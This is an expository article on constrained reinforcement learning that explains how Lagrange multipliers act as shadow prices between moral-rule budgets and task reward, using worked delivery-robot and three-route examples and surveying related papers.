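# Lagrange multipliers as exchange rates between moral constraints and reward

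## How a moral rule becomes a budget with a multiplier

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer also sets a ceiling on some quantity, such as energy use, collisions or broken rules, and training searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward under that ceiling. A widely used technique gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, a number that sets how heavily a breach counts against reward, and adjusts it during training. Economists call the value it should settle on a shadow price, which is what one more unit of a limited resource would be worth.

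If the limit is a moral rule, the multiplier looks like an exchange rate between keeping the rule and doing the job well. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 deliveries a day and can save time by cutting through a pedestrian zone. The shortcut saves six minutes on 20 of the deliveries, three minutes on 30, and one minute on the other 50. A robot trained only for speed takes the shortcut every time and saves 260 minutes a day. Each crossing that training prevents loses between one and six of those minutes. How much task value does the trained system give up for each violation avoided, and what does that figure mean?

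### The constrained problem

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divide the problem in the same way. Reward captures the mission, such as getting from A to B quickly, and ethical or social rules restrict how the system may carry it out. They write the rules in a formal logic of obligation, which prohibits whole classes of behaviour. The approach that produces a multiplier is more permissive because it counts violations and allows them up to a limit.

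Four terms are enough to state it. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random with set probabilities. The *return* is the total task reward a policy earns on average, here minutes saved per day. The *cost* is the expected number of violations the policy commits, or a weighted sum if some violations count for more than others. The *budget*, written d, is the largest cost the designer allows. The problem is then:

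maximise return(π) over all policies π, subject to cost(π) ≤ d

A moral rule can be written as a constraint in a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step choice in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the action taken. The constrained version minimises one cost while keeping the others below set limits. The standard reference, Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), uses engineering examples in which a single controller has to keep delays and losses down while increasing throughput. Here, the moral rule takes the place of the limit on delay.

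Because the cost is an average, a budget of ten crossings a day permits twenty crossings on Monday and none on Tuesday. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, this is not true in general once there are constraints. If the robot cannot tell its 20 six-minute deliveries apart, the best way to use a budget of ten crossings is to toss a coin for each delivery. Most papers also give less weight to events late in a run, so their budget caps a discounted sum instead of a plain count.

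### Fixing a penalty or fixing a budget

The simplest way to keep the robot out of the zone is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every crossing, with no budget, and train as usual. The robot then takes a shortcut through the zone whenever the time saved is worth more than the penalty.

| Penalty per crossing (minutes) | Crossings a day | Minutes saved a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 260 |
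| 2 | 50 | 210 |
| 4 | 20 | 120 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

The designer sets the penalty in the left-hand column and has to accept the resulting number of crossings in the middle one. If the city would tolerate ten crossings, no penalty reliably produces that number. With a penalty below six minutes the robot crosses at least 20 times, above six it never crosses, and at exactly six it has no reason to prefer any number between 0 and 20.

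In a real task, designers don't have the savings written out like this, so they search for a workable penalty by trial. Roy and colleagues, working on video game characters, measured how badly this search scales. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy in reserve 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained a separate agent for every combination. With the marker requirement alone, all seven weights satisfied it, and many also left the agent good at navigating. With the lava requirement added, two of 49 combinations produced an agent that met both requirements and still navigated well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations produced an agent that met them all and navigated well.

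Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. One of their examples minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. Every penalty coefficient under 1 sends x to π/2, where sin x is at its maximum and breaks the constraint. Every coefficient over 1 sends x to 0, which easily satisfies the constraint but makes cos x as large as possible. The correct solution lies between these two points, and no coefficient produces it.

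Ramirez and colleagues also ran a classification task with a target of 70% for one average predicted probability. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they fixed the target and let training adjust the weight, 15 of the 20 adjustment speeds they tried hit it, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement. They concede that a finer search might well have found a suitable coefficient, so the experiment is better evidence of how hard fixed penalties are to tune than of what they can achieve.

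Their argument about accountability matters more for a moral rule, and it would hold even if tuning took no effort. "At most ten crossings a day" is a claim about the robot that an inspector can check and residents can object to. "A penalty of four minutes" doesn't commit the designer to any particular conduct, and a developer who lowers it to three relaxes the rule while appearing only to adjust a training setting. Ramirez and colleagues do allow penalties where a quantity is a soft preference or where nobody can name a sensible threshold. Many moral considerations are like that, including courtesy, which is hard to express as a limit.

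Machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into automated decisions, has a way to compute the fixed penalty instead of guessing it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the "ethical embedding", a single reward that combines the task and moral objectives so that every optimal policy is also morally optimal. An algorithm finds the smallest weight on the moral objective that guarantees this. For the delivery robot, that weight is just above six minutes, and the robot never enters the zone. The method suits rules that task performance should never override, but it can't express a budget such as "ten a day".

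### The Lagrangian and the update

The budgeted problem becomes trainable once the ceiling moves into the objective. The combined expression is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = return(π) − λ × (cost(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy and λ is the multiplier. The bracket is the policy's violations minus the budget. The multiplier converts that difference into units of reward, so for the robot λ is measured in minutes per crossing. When λ is fixed, the term λ × d is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises L is the one a fixed penalty of λ per violation would produce.

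Training now adjusts λ as well as the policy, choosing the policy to maximize L and λ to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers its L without limit, so that policy can't be the solution. If a policy stays within budget, its L is smallest at λ = 0, where L equals the return. The solution is therefore the policy with the highest return among those within budget, as the original problem required.

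In practice the two searches alternate. The system improves its policy for the current λ, the training code estimates the cost, and then it applies the *dual ascent* update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (cost − d))

The step size η controls how fast λ moves. Exceeding the budget raises λ, staying under it lowers λ, and the max keeps λ from going negative, since a negative λ would reward violations. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is this rule with η set to zero.

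To work through the robot's case by hand, let d = 10 and η = 0.05, start from λ = 0, and suppose the robot finds its best policy between updates. With no penalty it crosses 100 times, 90 over budget, so λ rises to 4.5. The one-minute and three-minute shortcuts are no longer worth taking, and crossings drop to 20. That is still ten over budget, so λ rises by 0.5 per update to 6.0 and then 6.5. At 6.5 even the best shortcuts are not worth taking, so crossings fall to zero and the next update returns λ to 6.0. From then on, λ alternates between 6.0 and 6.5 while crossings alternate between 20 and 0, averaging the budget of ten. This assumes that the robot keeps crossing when penalty and saving are equal. An eleventh permitted crossing would also save exactly six minutes. There is a general reason for this match with λ = 6.0, though it requires certain conditions and a proof. The oscillation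 is mild here but can be severe in real training.

*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits a vehicle's power use, which it estimates as the average power over the latest batch of experience, and keeps the multiplier λ between a lower and an upper bound. The designer sets the power limit, and training finds the multiplier that meets it for each vehicle and task.

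### What the designer settles before training

Before a rule can have a multiplier, somebody must decide what its cost counts. Roy and colleagues recommend a yes-or-no indicator, which equals one whenever the system shows the unwanted behaviour. The average cost is then a frequency, so the budget is easy to read, such as "on lava at most 1% of the time". The choice of event still matters a lot. If the robot's cost counts entries into the pedestrian zone, a robot that drives in once and stays all day commits one violation. If it counts seconds inside, a fast dash through a crowd adds less to the total than a slow and careful crossing.

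The designer next has to weight the violations. A crossing at three in the morning and a crossing that makes a child jump aside may both be violations, but a designer who thinks the second is fifty times worse has to put that factor of fifty into the cost. The designer makes this moral comparison by hand, before the multiplier sets the exchange rate between a unit of that cost and reward.

The field's habits in setting the budget are not reassuring. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) remark in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people often set cost limits to arbitrary values without considering how restrictive they are for the task. Roy and colleagues describe an earlier project whose researchers first trained a system without constraints, looked at how much cost it typically incurred, and chose thresholds from that range.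 This is reasonable for a benchmark, but for a moral rule it would make the amount of wrongdoing the designer tolerates depend on how much the unconstrained system would have committed. A regulator or the people who walk in the zone seem better placed to choose the number, which a budget at least allows them to do.

A budget also implies that once a system meets its threshold, further improvement makes it no safer, an idea Spoor and colleagues cite from earlier work on safety benchmarks. Dual ascent builds this in, because λ falls towards zero while cost stays below the budget, and the rule drops out of the training signal. This fits a power limit well but a pedestrian zone less well, because the ninth crossing of the day may frighten someone as much as the eleventh.

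The designer can instead constrain the reward. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) sets a floor under task reward and minimises cost above that floor. The robot would then have to save at least 60 minutes a day with as few crossings as possible. The multiplier now weighs reward instead of violations, so a large λ indicates that the task is hard to accomplish, the reverse of its usual meaning.

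### Where the multiplier came from

Shadow prices began in production planning. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was asked to help a plywood trust allocate work among its machines, and he found that the best plan came with multipliers that gave the value of each scarce resource. Tjalling Koopmans reached related results in the 1940s while working on wartime shipping, and the two shared the 1975 Nobel prize in economics. The prices are called "shadow" prices because they are calculated through the optimisation rather than set by a market.

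Hirofumi Uzawa proposed the update rule in 1958 as a way to solve constrained problems. It alternates between changing the plan to increase the Lagrangian and changing the multipliers to decrease it. A multiplier rises while its constraint is violated, much as a price rises while demand exceeds supply. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, studied the Lagrangian for sequential decisions, and in 2005 Vivek Borkar applied it to reinforcement learning with a method that updates the policy quickly and the multiplier slowly. Chen Tessler, Daniel Mankowitz and Shie Mannor used the same two speeds in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), where they call the multiplier λ a "penalty coefficient".

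Later papers make the economic reading explicit. *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates* (2020), on industrial control, defines a shadow price as the marginal improvement in the objective when a constraint's bound loosens, and uses these prices to weight its penalties. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching databases of linked facts, has separate multipliers for search size, interaction steps and text length, and treats raising a multiplier as raising the price of the corresponding resource.

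In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) compares a learned multiplier with its exact value. His simulated factory maximises profit under a carbon budget, which he set at 30% of what the factory would emit if it maximised profit without a budget. The factory has only 18 possible states, so he could compute the multiplier, or shadow price, exactly as 1.20 units of profit per ton of carbon dioxide. Dual ascent settled at 1.40 across ten training runs, about a sixth too high, and the trained factory emitted somewhat less than its budget allowed.

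## Why the multiplier equals a price of compliance

In the delivery example λ settled next to 6, and one more permitted crossing would also have saved six minutes. To see why the two numbers agree, write V(d) for the highest return that any policy can earn while its cost stays within the budget d:

V(d) = maximum of return(π) over all policies π with cost(π) ≤ d

The graph of V against d is the *frontier*, and its slope is the *shadow price* of the rule. For the delivery robot, the slope is 6 minutes per crossing up to a budget of 20, then 3 up to 50, then 1 up to 100. Dual ascent doesn't compute this graph, but under fairly mild conditions λ ends up close to the slope at the designer's budget.

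### Three routes

As a smaller example, suppose a robot can take one of three routes for a single trip. Route A brings a return of 10 with 2 violations on average, route B brings 8 with 0.5 violations, and route C brings 5 with none.

If the budget is 0.25 violations per trip, route B is over the limit and route C uses none of the allowance. The robot does better by tossing a fair coin between B and C, which gives an average of 0.25 violations and a return of 6.5. With a budget of 1, it should take B on two trips out of three and A on the other, for an average return of about 8.67. Mixing A with C is never worthwhile. A mix of the two that averages 0.5 violations returns only 6.25, while B alone returns 8 with the same average.

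| Budget d | Best return V(d) | Best policy | Valid values of λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | C | 6 or more |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | half B, half C | 6 |
| 0.5 | 8 | B | 4/3 to 6 |
| 1 | 8.67 | two-thirds B, one-third A | 4/3 |
| 2 | 10 | A | 0 to 4/3 |
| 3 | 10 | A | 0 |

The frontier rises from 5 to 8 between 0 and 0.5 violations, a slope of 6, and from 8 to 10 between 0.5 and 2 violations, a slope of 4/3. Beyond 2 violations it is flat, because the robot already takes its most rewarding route.

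### Why the frontier only flattens

Each extra unit of budget in this example is worth at most as much as the one before it. A curve with this property is concave, and interpreting λ as a price depends on it. The three-route frontier is concave because the robot can toss a coin to choose between routes. For a system that acts over many steps, the reason for concavity is less obvious, since averaging two policies does not necessarily average their results.

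A robot can reach a shortcut only by turning left at two junctions in a row. One policy turns left at both, and another turns right at both. A policy halfway between them, with an even chance of turning left at each junction, reaches the shortcut on a quarter of trips rather than half. Averaging how often the robot takes each action in each place fixes this. Half the trips then turn left at the first junction, and every trip that arrives at the second junction turns left there too, so half the trips reach the shortcut.

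Researchers call this table of frequencies, with one entry for each pair of state and action, the *occupancy measure* of a policy. As Rawat explains, Altman used it to turn the constrained problem into a linear program, in which the goal and every limit are weighted sums of the unknowns. Return is each frequency times its reward, added up, and cost is each frequency times its violations. The frequencies must also be consistent with one another: the system has to leave each state as often as it enters it, with an adjustment for where runs begin and for discounting. The linear program for Rawat's carbon-budget factory has 144 unknowns. The route example has three, the shares a, b and c of trips on each route:

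maximise 10a + 8b + 5c, subject to 2a + 0.5b ≤ d and a + b + c = 1, with no share negative

The frontier is concave because the best occupancy measures for two different budgets can be averaged. The average still satisfies the consistency conditions, so some policy produces it. That policy's cost is at most the average of the two budgets, and its return is the average of the two best returns. The best policy for the average budget must do at least as well, so the frontier never dips below a straight line between two of its points. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) uses this argument for systems with continuous states and actions, where nobody could write out the linear program.

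The linear program also limits how much randomness the best policy needs. Rawat notes that with K budgets, some optimal policy mixes at most K + 1 deterministic policies, so a problem with one budget never requires mixing more than two.

Concavity also explains why no fixed penalty could hit the target in the sine and cosine problem from Ramirez and colleagues. That problem doesn't allow random choice between values of x, and its frontier is not concave. If the limit on sin x is 0.6, the best single x gives cos x = 0.8. Choosing x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise keeps the average of sin x at 0.6 and lowers the average of cos x to 0.4. With such mixtures the frontier is a straight line of slope 1, and 1 is the penalty coefficient at which the penalised solution jumps from one end to the other.

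### From the slope to the multiplier

The highest value that the Lagrangian can take at a given λ is known as the dual function:

g(λ) = maximum over π of [return(π) − λ × cost(π)] + λ × d

For any λ, g(λ) is at least V(d), because a policy within budget has a Lagrangian at least as large as its return. Training minimizes g over λ. With d = 0.25, g is 10 at λ = 0, falls to 6.75 at λ = 5 and 6.5 at λ = 6, then rises to 6.75 at λ = 7. The minimum of 6.5 equals the return of the coin toss between B and C. No policy within budget can return more than g(λ) for any λ, so the coin toss is optimal.

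The difference between the smallest g and V(d) is the *duality gap*, and here it is zero. When it is zero, the multiplier must be a slope of the frontier, by the following steps. Let λ* be the value that minimises g at budget d, and take any other budget d′. The best policy at d′ has a return of V(d′) and a cost of at most d′. Its return minus λ* times its cost can't exceed the maximum over all policies, which is V(d) − λ* × d. Rearranging gives

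V(d′) ≤ V(d) + λ* × (d′ − d)

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope λ* that touches the frontier at d, and the whole frontier lies on or below it. If the frontier has no corner at d, only one line can do this, so λ* equals the slope of the frontier at d. Economists call this an envelope property.

Rawat checked this on an example with an exact solution, in which an engine has low or high mileage and replacements may take up at most 0.2 of discounted time. The best policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.4074 and has a return of 4.6727, with a multiplier of 6.0909. Rawat then moved the budget slightly up and down, solved the problem again, and found that the best return changed by 6.0909 per unit of budget, the same as the multiplier. The best deterministic policy within budget never replaces the engine and has a return of 3.4545. The difference between the two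 returns is almost exactly 0.2 × 6.0909, so the best return rises in a straight line as the budget goes from zero to 0.2.

### Corners, idle rules and prohibitions

At a budget of 0.5, the three-route frontier has a corner, and every λ from 4/3 to 6 is optimal. Tightening the budget slightly would reduce return by 6 per violation, while loosening it slightly would increase return by 4/3 per violation. So a trained multiplier of 3 is optimal but equals neither rate.

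Dual ascent's choice among these values is arbitrary and can depend on where λ starts. Suppose the step size is 1 and λ starts at zero. The robot takes route A and exceeds the budget by 1.5, so λ rises to 1.5. The robot then switches to B, whose cost matches the budget exactly, and λ stays at 1.5. If λ starts at 10.2 instead, the robot takes route C, and λ falls by 0.5 at a time until it reaches 5.7, where the robot switches to B and λ stops changing. Two developers using these starting values with the same rule, budget and routes would, without either making a mistake, report prices almost four times apart.

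A budget of 2 or more no longer holds the robot back. With d = 3, the robot takes route A, stays one violation under the limit, and would gain nothing from a larger allowance, so λ* = 0. The general condition is *complementary slackness*:

λ* × (cost − d) = 0

Either the best policy uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero. A zero multiplier means that the limit doesn't reduce the reward the best policy earns. This can happen because the budget is too loose to restrict the robot, or because the rule is strict but the task gives the robot no reason to break it.

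A budget of zero represents an absolute prohibition. Such a budget can only be raised, so the multiplier λ can take any value from 6 upward, where 6 is the slope just above zero. Training also biases λ, because the cost can't fall below zero and dual ascent therefore never lowers it. Its final value is the one it reached after the last violation.

The question-answering system *CLAUSE* lets a user set either budgets for its resources or what its paper calls equivalent prices. In the route example, a price of 6 corresponds to every budget from 0 to 0.5, and a budget of 0.5 corresponds to every price from 4/3 to 6. A user who switches between budgets and prices may therefore get a noticeably different system.

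### The marginal price and the average price

At d = 0.25 the robot's price is 6 per violation, but the rule lowers its return by an average of only 2 for each violation it prevents. Without the rule the robot would take route A, with a return of 10 and 2 violations. Under the rule its return is 6.5 with 0.25 violations, so it gives up 3.5 in return to avoid 1.75 violations. Moving from A to B avoids the first 1.5 violations and lowers the return by 4/3 per violation. Moving halfway from B to C avoids another 0.25 and lowers the return by 6 per violation.

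Multiplying the multiplier by the number of violations avoided gives 6 × 1.75 = 10.5, which is three times the real loss and more than the robot would earn with no rule. Because the frontier is concave, a correct multiplier is never smaller than the average loss per violation avoided, measured from the unconstrained policy, so this calculation never understates the loss. The multiplier equals that average only where the frontier is a straight line, as in Rawat's engine example.

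The price also holds only for small changes. If the designer raises the budget from 0.25 by one whole violation, to 1.25, the best return rises from 6.5 to 9. The gain is 2.5, not 6, because the rate of 6 applies only up to a budget of 0.5. That makes 6 a poor guide for a rule about rare and serious events, where the relevant change is one whole event. λ also depends on how the designer scaled reward and cost, so expressing the price in a usable unit is a separate problem.

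### Knowing the price without knowing the behaviour

Suppose the designer knows the correct multiplier, 6, for a budget of 0.25, subtracts 6 per violation from the reward, and trains in the ordinary way. After the penalty, route A is worth −2, while B is worth 8 − 3 = 5 and C is also worth 5. Every mixture of B and C is therefore worth 5 too, including the even mixture that solves the problem. Ordinary training may instead return B, which has twice the permitted violations, or C, which earns 1.5 less than the budget allows.

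Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) proved the general version in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Every policy that solves the constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but the reverse need not hold. If only one policy maximises the Lagrangian, it must solve the constrained problem, so the price λ* is enough to recover it. They argue that problems with several maximisers are probably widespread. Whenever the constrained problem needs a randomised policy, at least one deterministic policy also maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, because that maximisation has no constraint.

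Their main example is a monitoring task in which λ* contains no information about behaviour. An agent moves between three regions, and its reward is the share of time it spends in region 0. It must also spend at least a third of its time in each of regions 1 and 2. It can't stay in region 0 for two steps in a row, and it can only move between regions 1 and 2 through region 0. Under the best policy, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability at each step, so it spends a third of its time in each region.

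We can put a weight on time spent in each required region. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends as much time as it can in region 0, which is half. If either weight is above 1, the agent settles permanently in the region with the larger weight. The correct policy is optimal only when both weights equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too, because a step in any region brings the same reward.

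Calvo-Fullana and colleagues get around this by adding the multiplier λ to what the policy observes, training the policy to respond well to every value of λ, and continuing the dual update after deployment. In the route example with a budget of 0.25, the robot would take C while λ is above 6 and B while it is below. A trip on B raises λ by as much as a trip on C lowers it, so in the long run the robot takes the two routes equally often.

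The theorem assumes that some policy satisfies every requirement with room to spare, that rewards are bounded, and that the estimates of each requirement's value are unbiased. The long-run average behaviour then satisfies the requirements with probability one, and its return falls short of the best possible by at most η × B²/2, where η is the step size of the dual update and B is the largest amount by which a single step can miss or exceed a requirement. The guarantee covers only this average, so it may not hold for the policy a developer ships when training stops.

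One of their simulations also shows that multipliers can be positive when complying cannot reduce reward. An agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, and the requirements that were harder to satisfy had higher average multipliers. The task reward was always zero, so the shadow price of every requirement was also zero. The multipliers were positive because, in this method, each one tracks the agent's accumulated shortfall. A log of them would rank the requirements by difficulty but would not show an exchange rate with reward.

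*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also adds a running record of the constraint to the policy's observations, but changes the reward by a bounded amount as the record changes. It contrasts this with an earlier method that sets the reward to minus infinity once the system has used up its allowance, which in effect makes the price infinite from then on.

### Conditions, and where they fail

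A price exists only if some policy can meet the budget. If route C is closed and the budget stays at 0.25, the least harmful option left is B, with 0.5 violations, so dual ascent raises λ after every trip without limit. A very large multiplier in a training log therefore doesn't show by itself whether compliance requires giving up a lot of reward or is impossible.

The second condition is strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition: some policy must have a cost strictly below the budget. It puts a ceiling on the price. If a policy has a return of R and a cost of c < d, the line that touches the frontier at d must pass on or above the point (c, R), which gives

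λ* ≤ (V(d) − R) / (d − c)

With d = 0.25 and route C as that policy, the ceiling is (6.5 − 5)/0.25 = 6, which equals the price. At d = 0 no policy has fewer violations than the budget allows, so there is no ceiling. With three routes, this only means that the price has no upper limit. With infinitely many routes, there may be no price at all. Suppose the robot can choose any level of violations x between 0 and 1 for a return of 5 + √x. The slope of this frontier is infinite at x = 0, so for any finite λ, a small enough violation adds more return than the penalty takes away, and no λ makes a perfectly compliant policy optimal.

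Paternain and colleagues proved that these conditions are nearly enough. The duality gap is zero if rewards are bounded, some policy is strictly within budget, and the system may use any policy, including randomised ones. This is not obvious, because return is not a concave function of the policy, as the example of the two junctions shows. Their proof uses the frontier, which is concave because occupancy measures can be averaged.

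Real systems can't use every possible policy. Suppose the robot can't choose between routes at random. With a budget of 0.25 it must take route C and gets a reward of 5, while the smallest value of g is 6.5, so there is a duality gap of 1.5. The multiplier is still 6, because it is the slope of the frontier for randomized policies, which this robot can't reach at this budget. A slightly larger budget doesn't increase the robot's reward, which stays at 5 until the budget reaches 0.5 and then jumps to 8.

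For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues limit the damage with a bound. Say that for any policy the network can produce one whose action probabilities, in every state, differ from it by at most ε in total. Solving the problem through multipliers then loses at most

(R + λ × C) × ε / (1 − γ)

where R and C are the largest reward and cost in a single step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the price at a slightly tighter budget. With R = C = 1, γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and λ = 6, the bound is 7, against a largest possible return of 100. The loss allowed grows with λ, so the guarantee is weakest for the rules that are most expensive to obey. If the slightly tighter budget is impossible to meet, λ is infinite and the bound is empty.

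They tested the effect on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and had to avoid the shorter, unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They made the policies coarser by making groups of neighbouring squares share one choice of action. The duality gap grew as the policies became coarser, and the agent failed to learn the task when the groups were very coarse. They also concede that most networks in use don't meet their assumption, because they output only the mean of an action, and sometimes its variance. A network that outputs one steering angle plus some noise can't split its trips evenly between routes B and C if a wall stands between them, because it would sometimes steer into the wall.

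The duality gap can also be positive with unrestricted policies if the designer is unsure how the world responds to the system's actions and wants the rule to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small counterexample in which a transition probability may lie anywhere between a lower and an upper value. The gap is positive unless the two values are equal. Someone writing a moral rule may well want this worst-case protection, but could then no longer interpret the multiplier exactly as a price.

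### The smallest weight that guarantees compliance

A designer who wants no violations at all can avoid the problem of indifference by setting the weight a little too high. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, builds the ethical embedding on this idea. He assumes that the designer controls the rewards in the environment but not how the agent learns. The agent may therefore learn any optimal policy, so every optimal policy has to be ethical.

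His running example is a street where a piece of garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent can throw it aside, which may hurt somebody, and arrive quickly for a task reward of 10. It can also carry it to a bin and arrive late for a reward of 5. The moral reward is +1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing. With a weight w on the moral reward, the bin is strictly better when

5 + w > 10 − w

which means w > 2.5. The threshold is the task reward at stake, 5, divided by the difference in moral reward, 2, so it is again the slope of a line between two options. At exactly 2.5 the agent is indifferent. Strictly speaking there is no smallest weight that works, only a threshold that the weight has to exceed.

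For the three routes, the threshold is λ = 6. Routes B and C tie there, and at any higher value C is the only best choice. The smallest valid multiplier for a budget of zero is also 6. Since the frontier is concave, 6 is its steepest slope, so a weight that guarantees full compliance is at least as large as the shadow price at any looser budget.

Only the threshold weight is a price, because it reflects what the robot gives up by taking route C. Penalties of 6.1 and 1,000 both exceed the threshold and send the robot down that route. In a two-agent version of the garbage problem published in 2020, Rodríguez Soto and his supervisors set both the penalty for harm and the reward for using the bin to 10, and noted that infinitely many other settings would satisfy their condition. Finding the threshold means working out part of the frontier, and the guarantee assumes that the agent reaches an optimal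 policy. No deep reinforcement learning algorithm comes with a proof that it finds the optimum, so Rodríguez Soto restricts himself to problems small enough for tabular methods, which store a separate value for each state and action.

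## Converting a logged multiplier into a price, for one rule and for several

The three-route robot's price of 6 was in task units because the example used the raw return and a plain count of violations. Most training code rescales both before updating the policy, so the logged λ balances the rescaled quantities. To get a price in task units, a developer has to undo every rescaling, including those that change from one update to the next.

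### Fixed and running scales

Suppose the code divides every reward by a and every cost by b. For a given λ, the policy maximises

return/a − λ × cost/b

Multiplying the whole expression by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Multiplying by a gives

return − (λ × a/b) × cost

so the price in task units is λ × a/b. If the log gives λ = 2, and the code divided reward by 4 and violations by 10, the price is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8 reward units per violation. Someone who took the 2 at face value would overstate the price two and a half times.

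Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying all rewards by ρ leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies λ* by ρ. They also showed that reward scale affects how long λ takes to reach λ*. They trained a simulated robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 and the same multiplier settings in each run. The learned λ grew roughly tenfold with each step up in reward scale, but in the run with the largest rewards it had not reached its full value by the end, so converting that final λ would understate the price even with the right scales.

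Often a is not a constant. *Running reward normalisation* divides each reward by an estimate of how widely rewards or returns have varied so far, and this estimate changes as the system learns. If b stays at 10 and the logged λ stays at 2 while a grows from 4 to 20, the price rises from 0.8 to 4. The conversion therefore needs the value of a from the same update as λ.

Some code also subtracts a running mean from the reward. If every episode has the same length, this lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change the price. If the robot can end an episode early, the subtraction favours shorter episodes when the mean is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The system then learns a slightly different task, and no conversion factor recovers the original price.

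A further rescaling happens inside the policy's update. Many algorithms work with *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that situation. There is one set of advantages for reward and another for cost, and code commonly divides advantages by their standard deviation σ within each batch of experience. What this does to the price depends on the order of operations:

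- If the code first combines the two sets, as reward advantage minus λ times cost advantage, and then divides the result, both terms shrink equally and the price doesn't change.
- If it divides each set by its own standard deviation, the price gains a factor of σ(reward)/σ(cost).
- If it divides only the reward advantages, the factor is σ(reward).

Dividing reward and cost separately by their spreads can raise the price of breaking a moral rule as violations become rarer, even if λ stays the same. For example, λ = 1, a reward spread of 3 and a cost spread of 0.5 give a price of 6. If the robot then learns to avoid most violations and the cost spread falls to 0.05, the price rises to 60, so the update penalises each remaining violation ten times as heavily.

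### The effective weight

A large λ also makes the policy's updates large, which can destabilise training. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ. Reward then gets a weight of 1/(1 + λ), and the rule gets λ/(1 + λ), its *effective weight*. At λ = 6 the effective weight is about 0.86, and reward has a seventh of the weight it would have without the rule. Dividing both terms by the same number doesn't change their ratio, so the price is still λ × a/b.

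A developer who logs only the effective weight u can recover λ as u/(1 − u), but rounding u causes large errors in λ when u is near 1. For example, u = 0.98 gives λ = 49, while u = 0.99 gives λ = 99.

The effective weight lies between 0 and 1, but as a measure of how much a rule counts in training, it still depends on the units. The table gives the three-route robot's settled λ at a budget of 0.25 under different scales. The price is 6 in every row.

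| Reward divided by | Violations divided by | Logged λ | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 0.98 |

The robot ends with the same mixture of routes in each case. The effective weight helps explain how fast the system learns the task while λ is high, but it can be compared across two projects only if they scale reward and cost in the same way.

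### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, both sides of the exchange rate are discounted sums. Roy and colleagues give the conversion for a yes-or-no cost. The discounted cost equals the share of time the system spends breaking the rule, multiplied by

Z = 1 + γ + γ² + … up to the end of the episode

where the share of time is itself weighted towards early steps. With γ = 0.99 and a long episode, Z is about 100, so breaking the rule 1% of the time comes to a discounted cost of 1. A price of 6 per discounted violation is then a price of 6 for each percentage point of time spent in violation.

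If reward and cost use the same γ and both arrive at a steady rate, Z cancels, and 6 is also the exchange rate between reward per step and violations per step. Z doesn't cancel if the code discounts only one of them. In an episode of 1,000 steps with steady violations, the plain count is ten times the discounted cost, so a price of 6 per discounted violation becomes 0.6 per counted violation.

Papers often mix discounted and undiscounted quantities. Stooke and colleagues define return as a discounted sum but apply the cost limit to the undiscounted total for an episode. Roy and colleagues state the budget as an undiscounted frequency, but the network that predicts future cost uses a discount for numerical stability. In such cases, λ takes its units from the reward and cost it balances in the policy's update. The cost in λ's own update only determines the value at which λ stops changing.

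*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) is a training method designed to bring a system back within budget faster. Its objective multiplies the cost term by 1/(1 − γ) but not the reward term, although both need that factor to stand for real changes in return and cost. Taken as written, the price is therefore λ/(1 − γ) rather than λ. At the paper's γ of 0.99, that is 100λ, so a logged λ of 0.06 would mean a price of 6.

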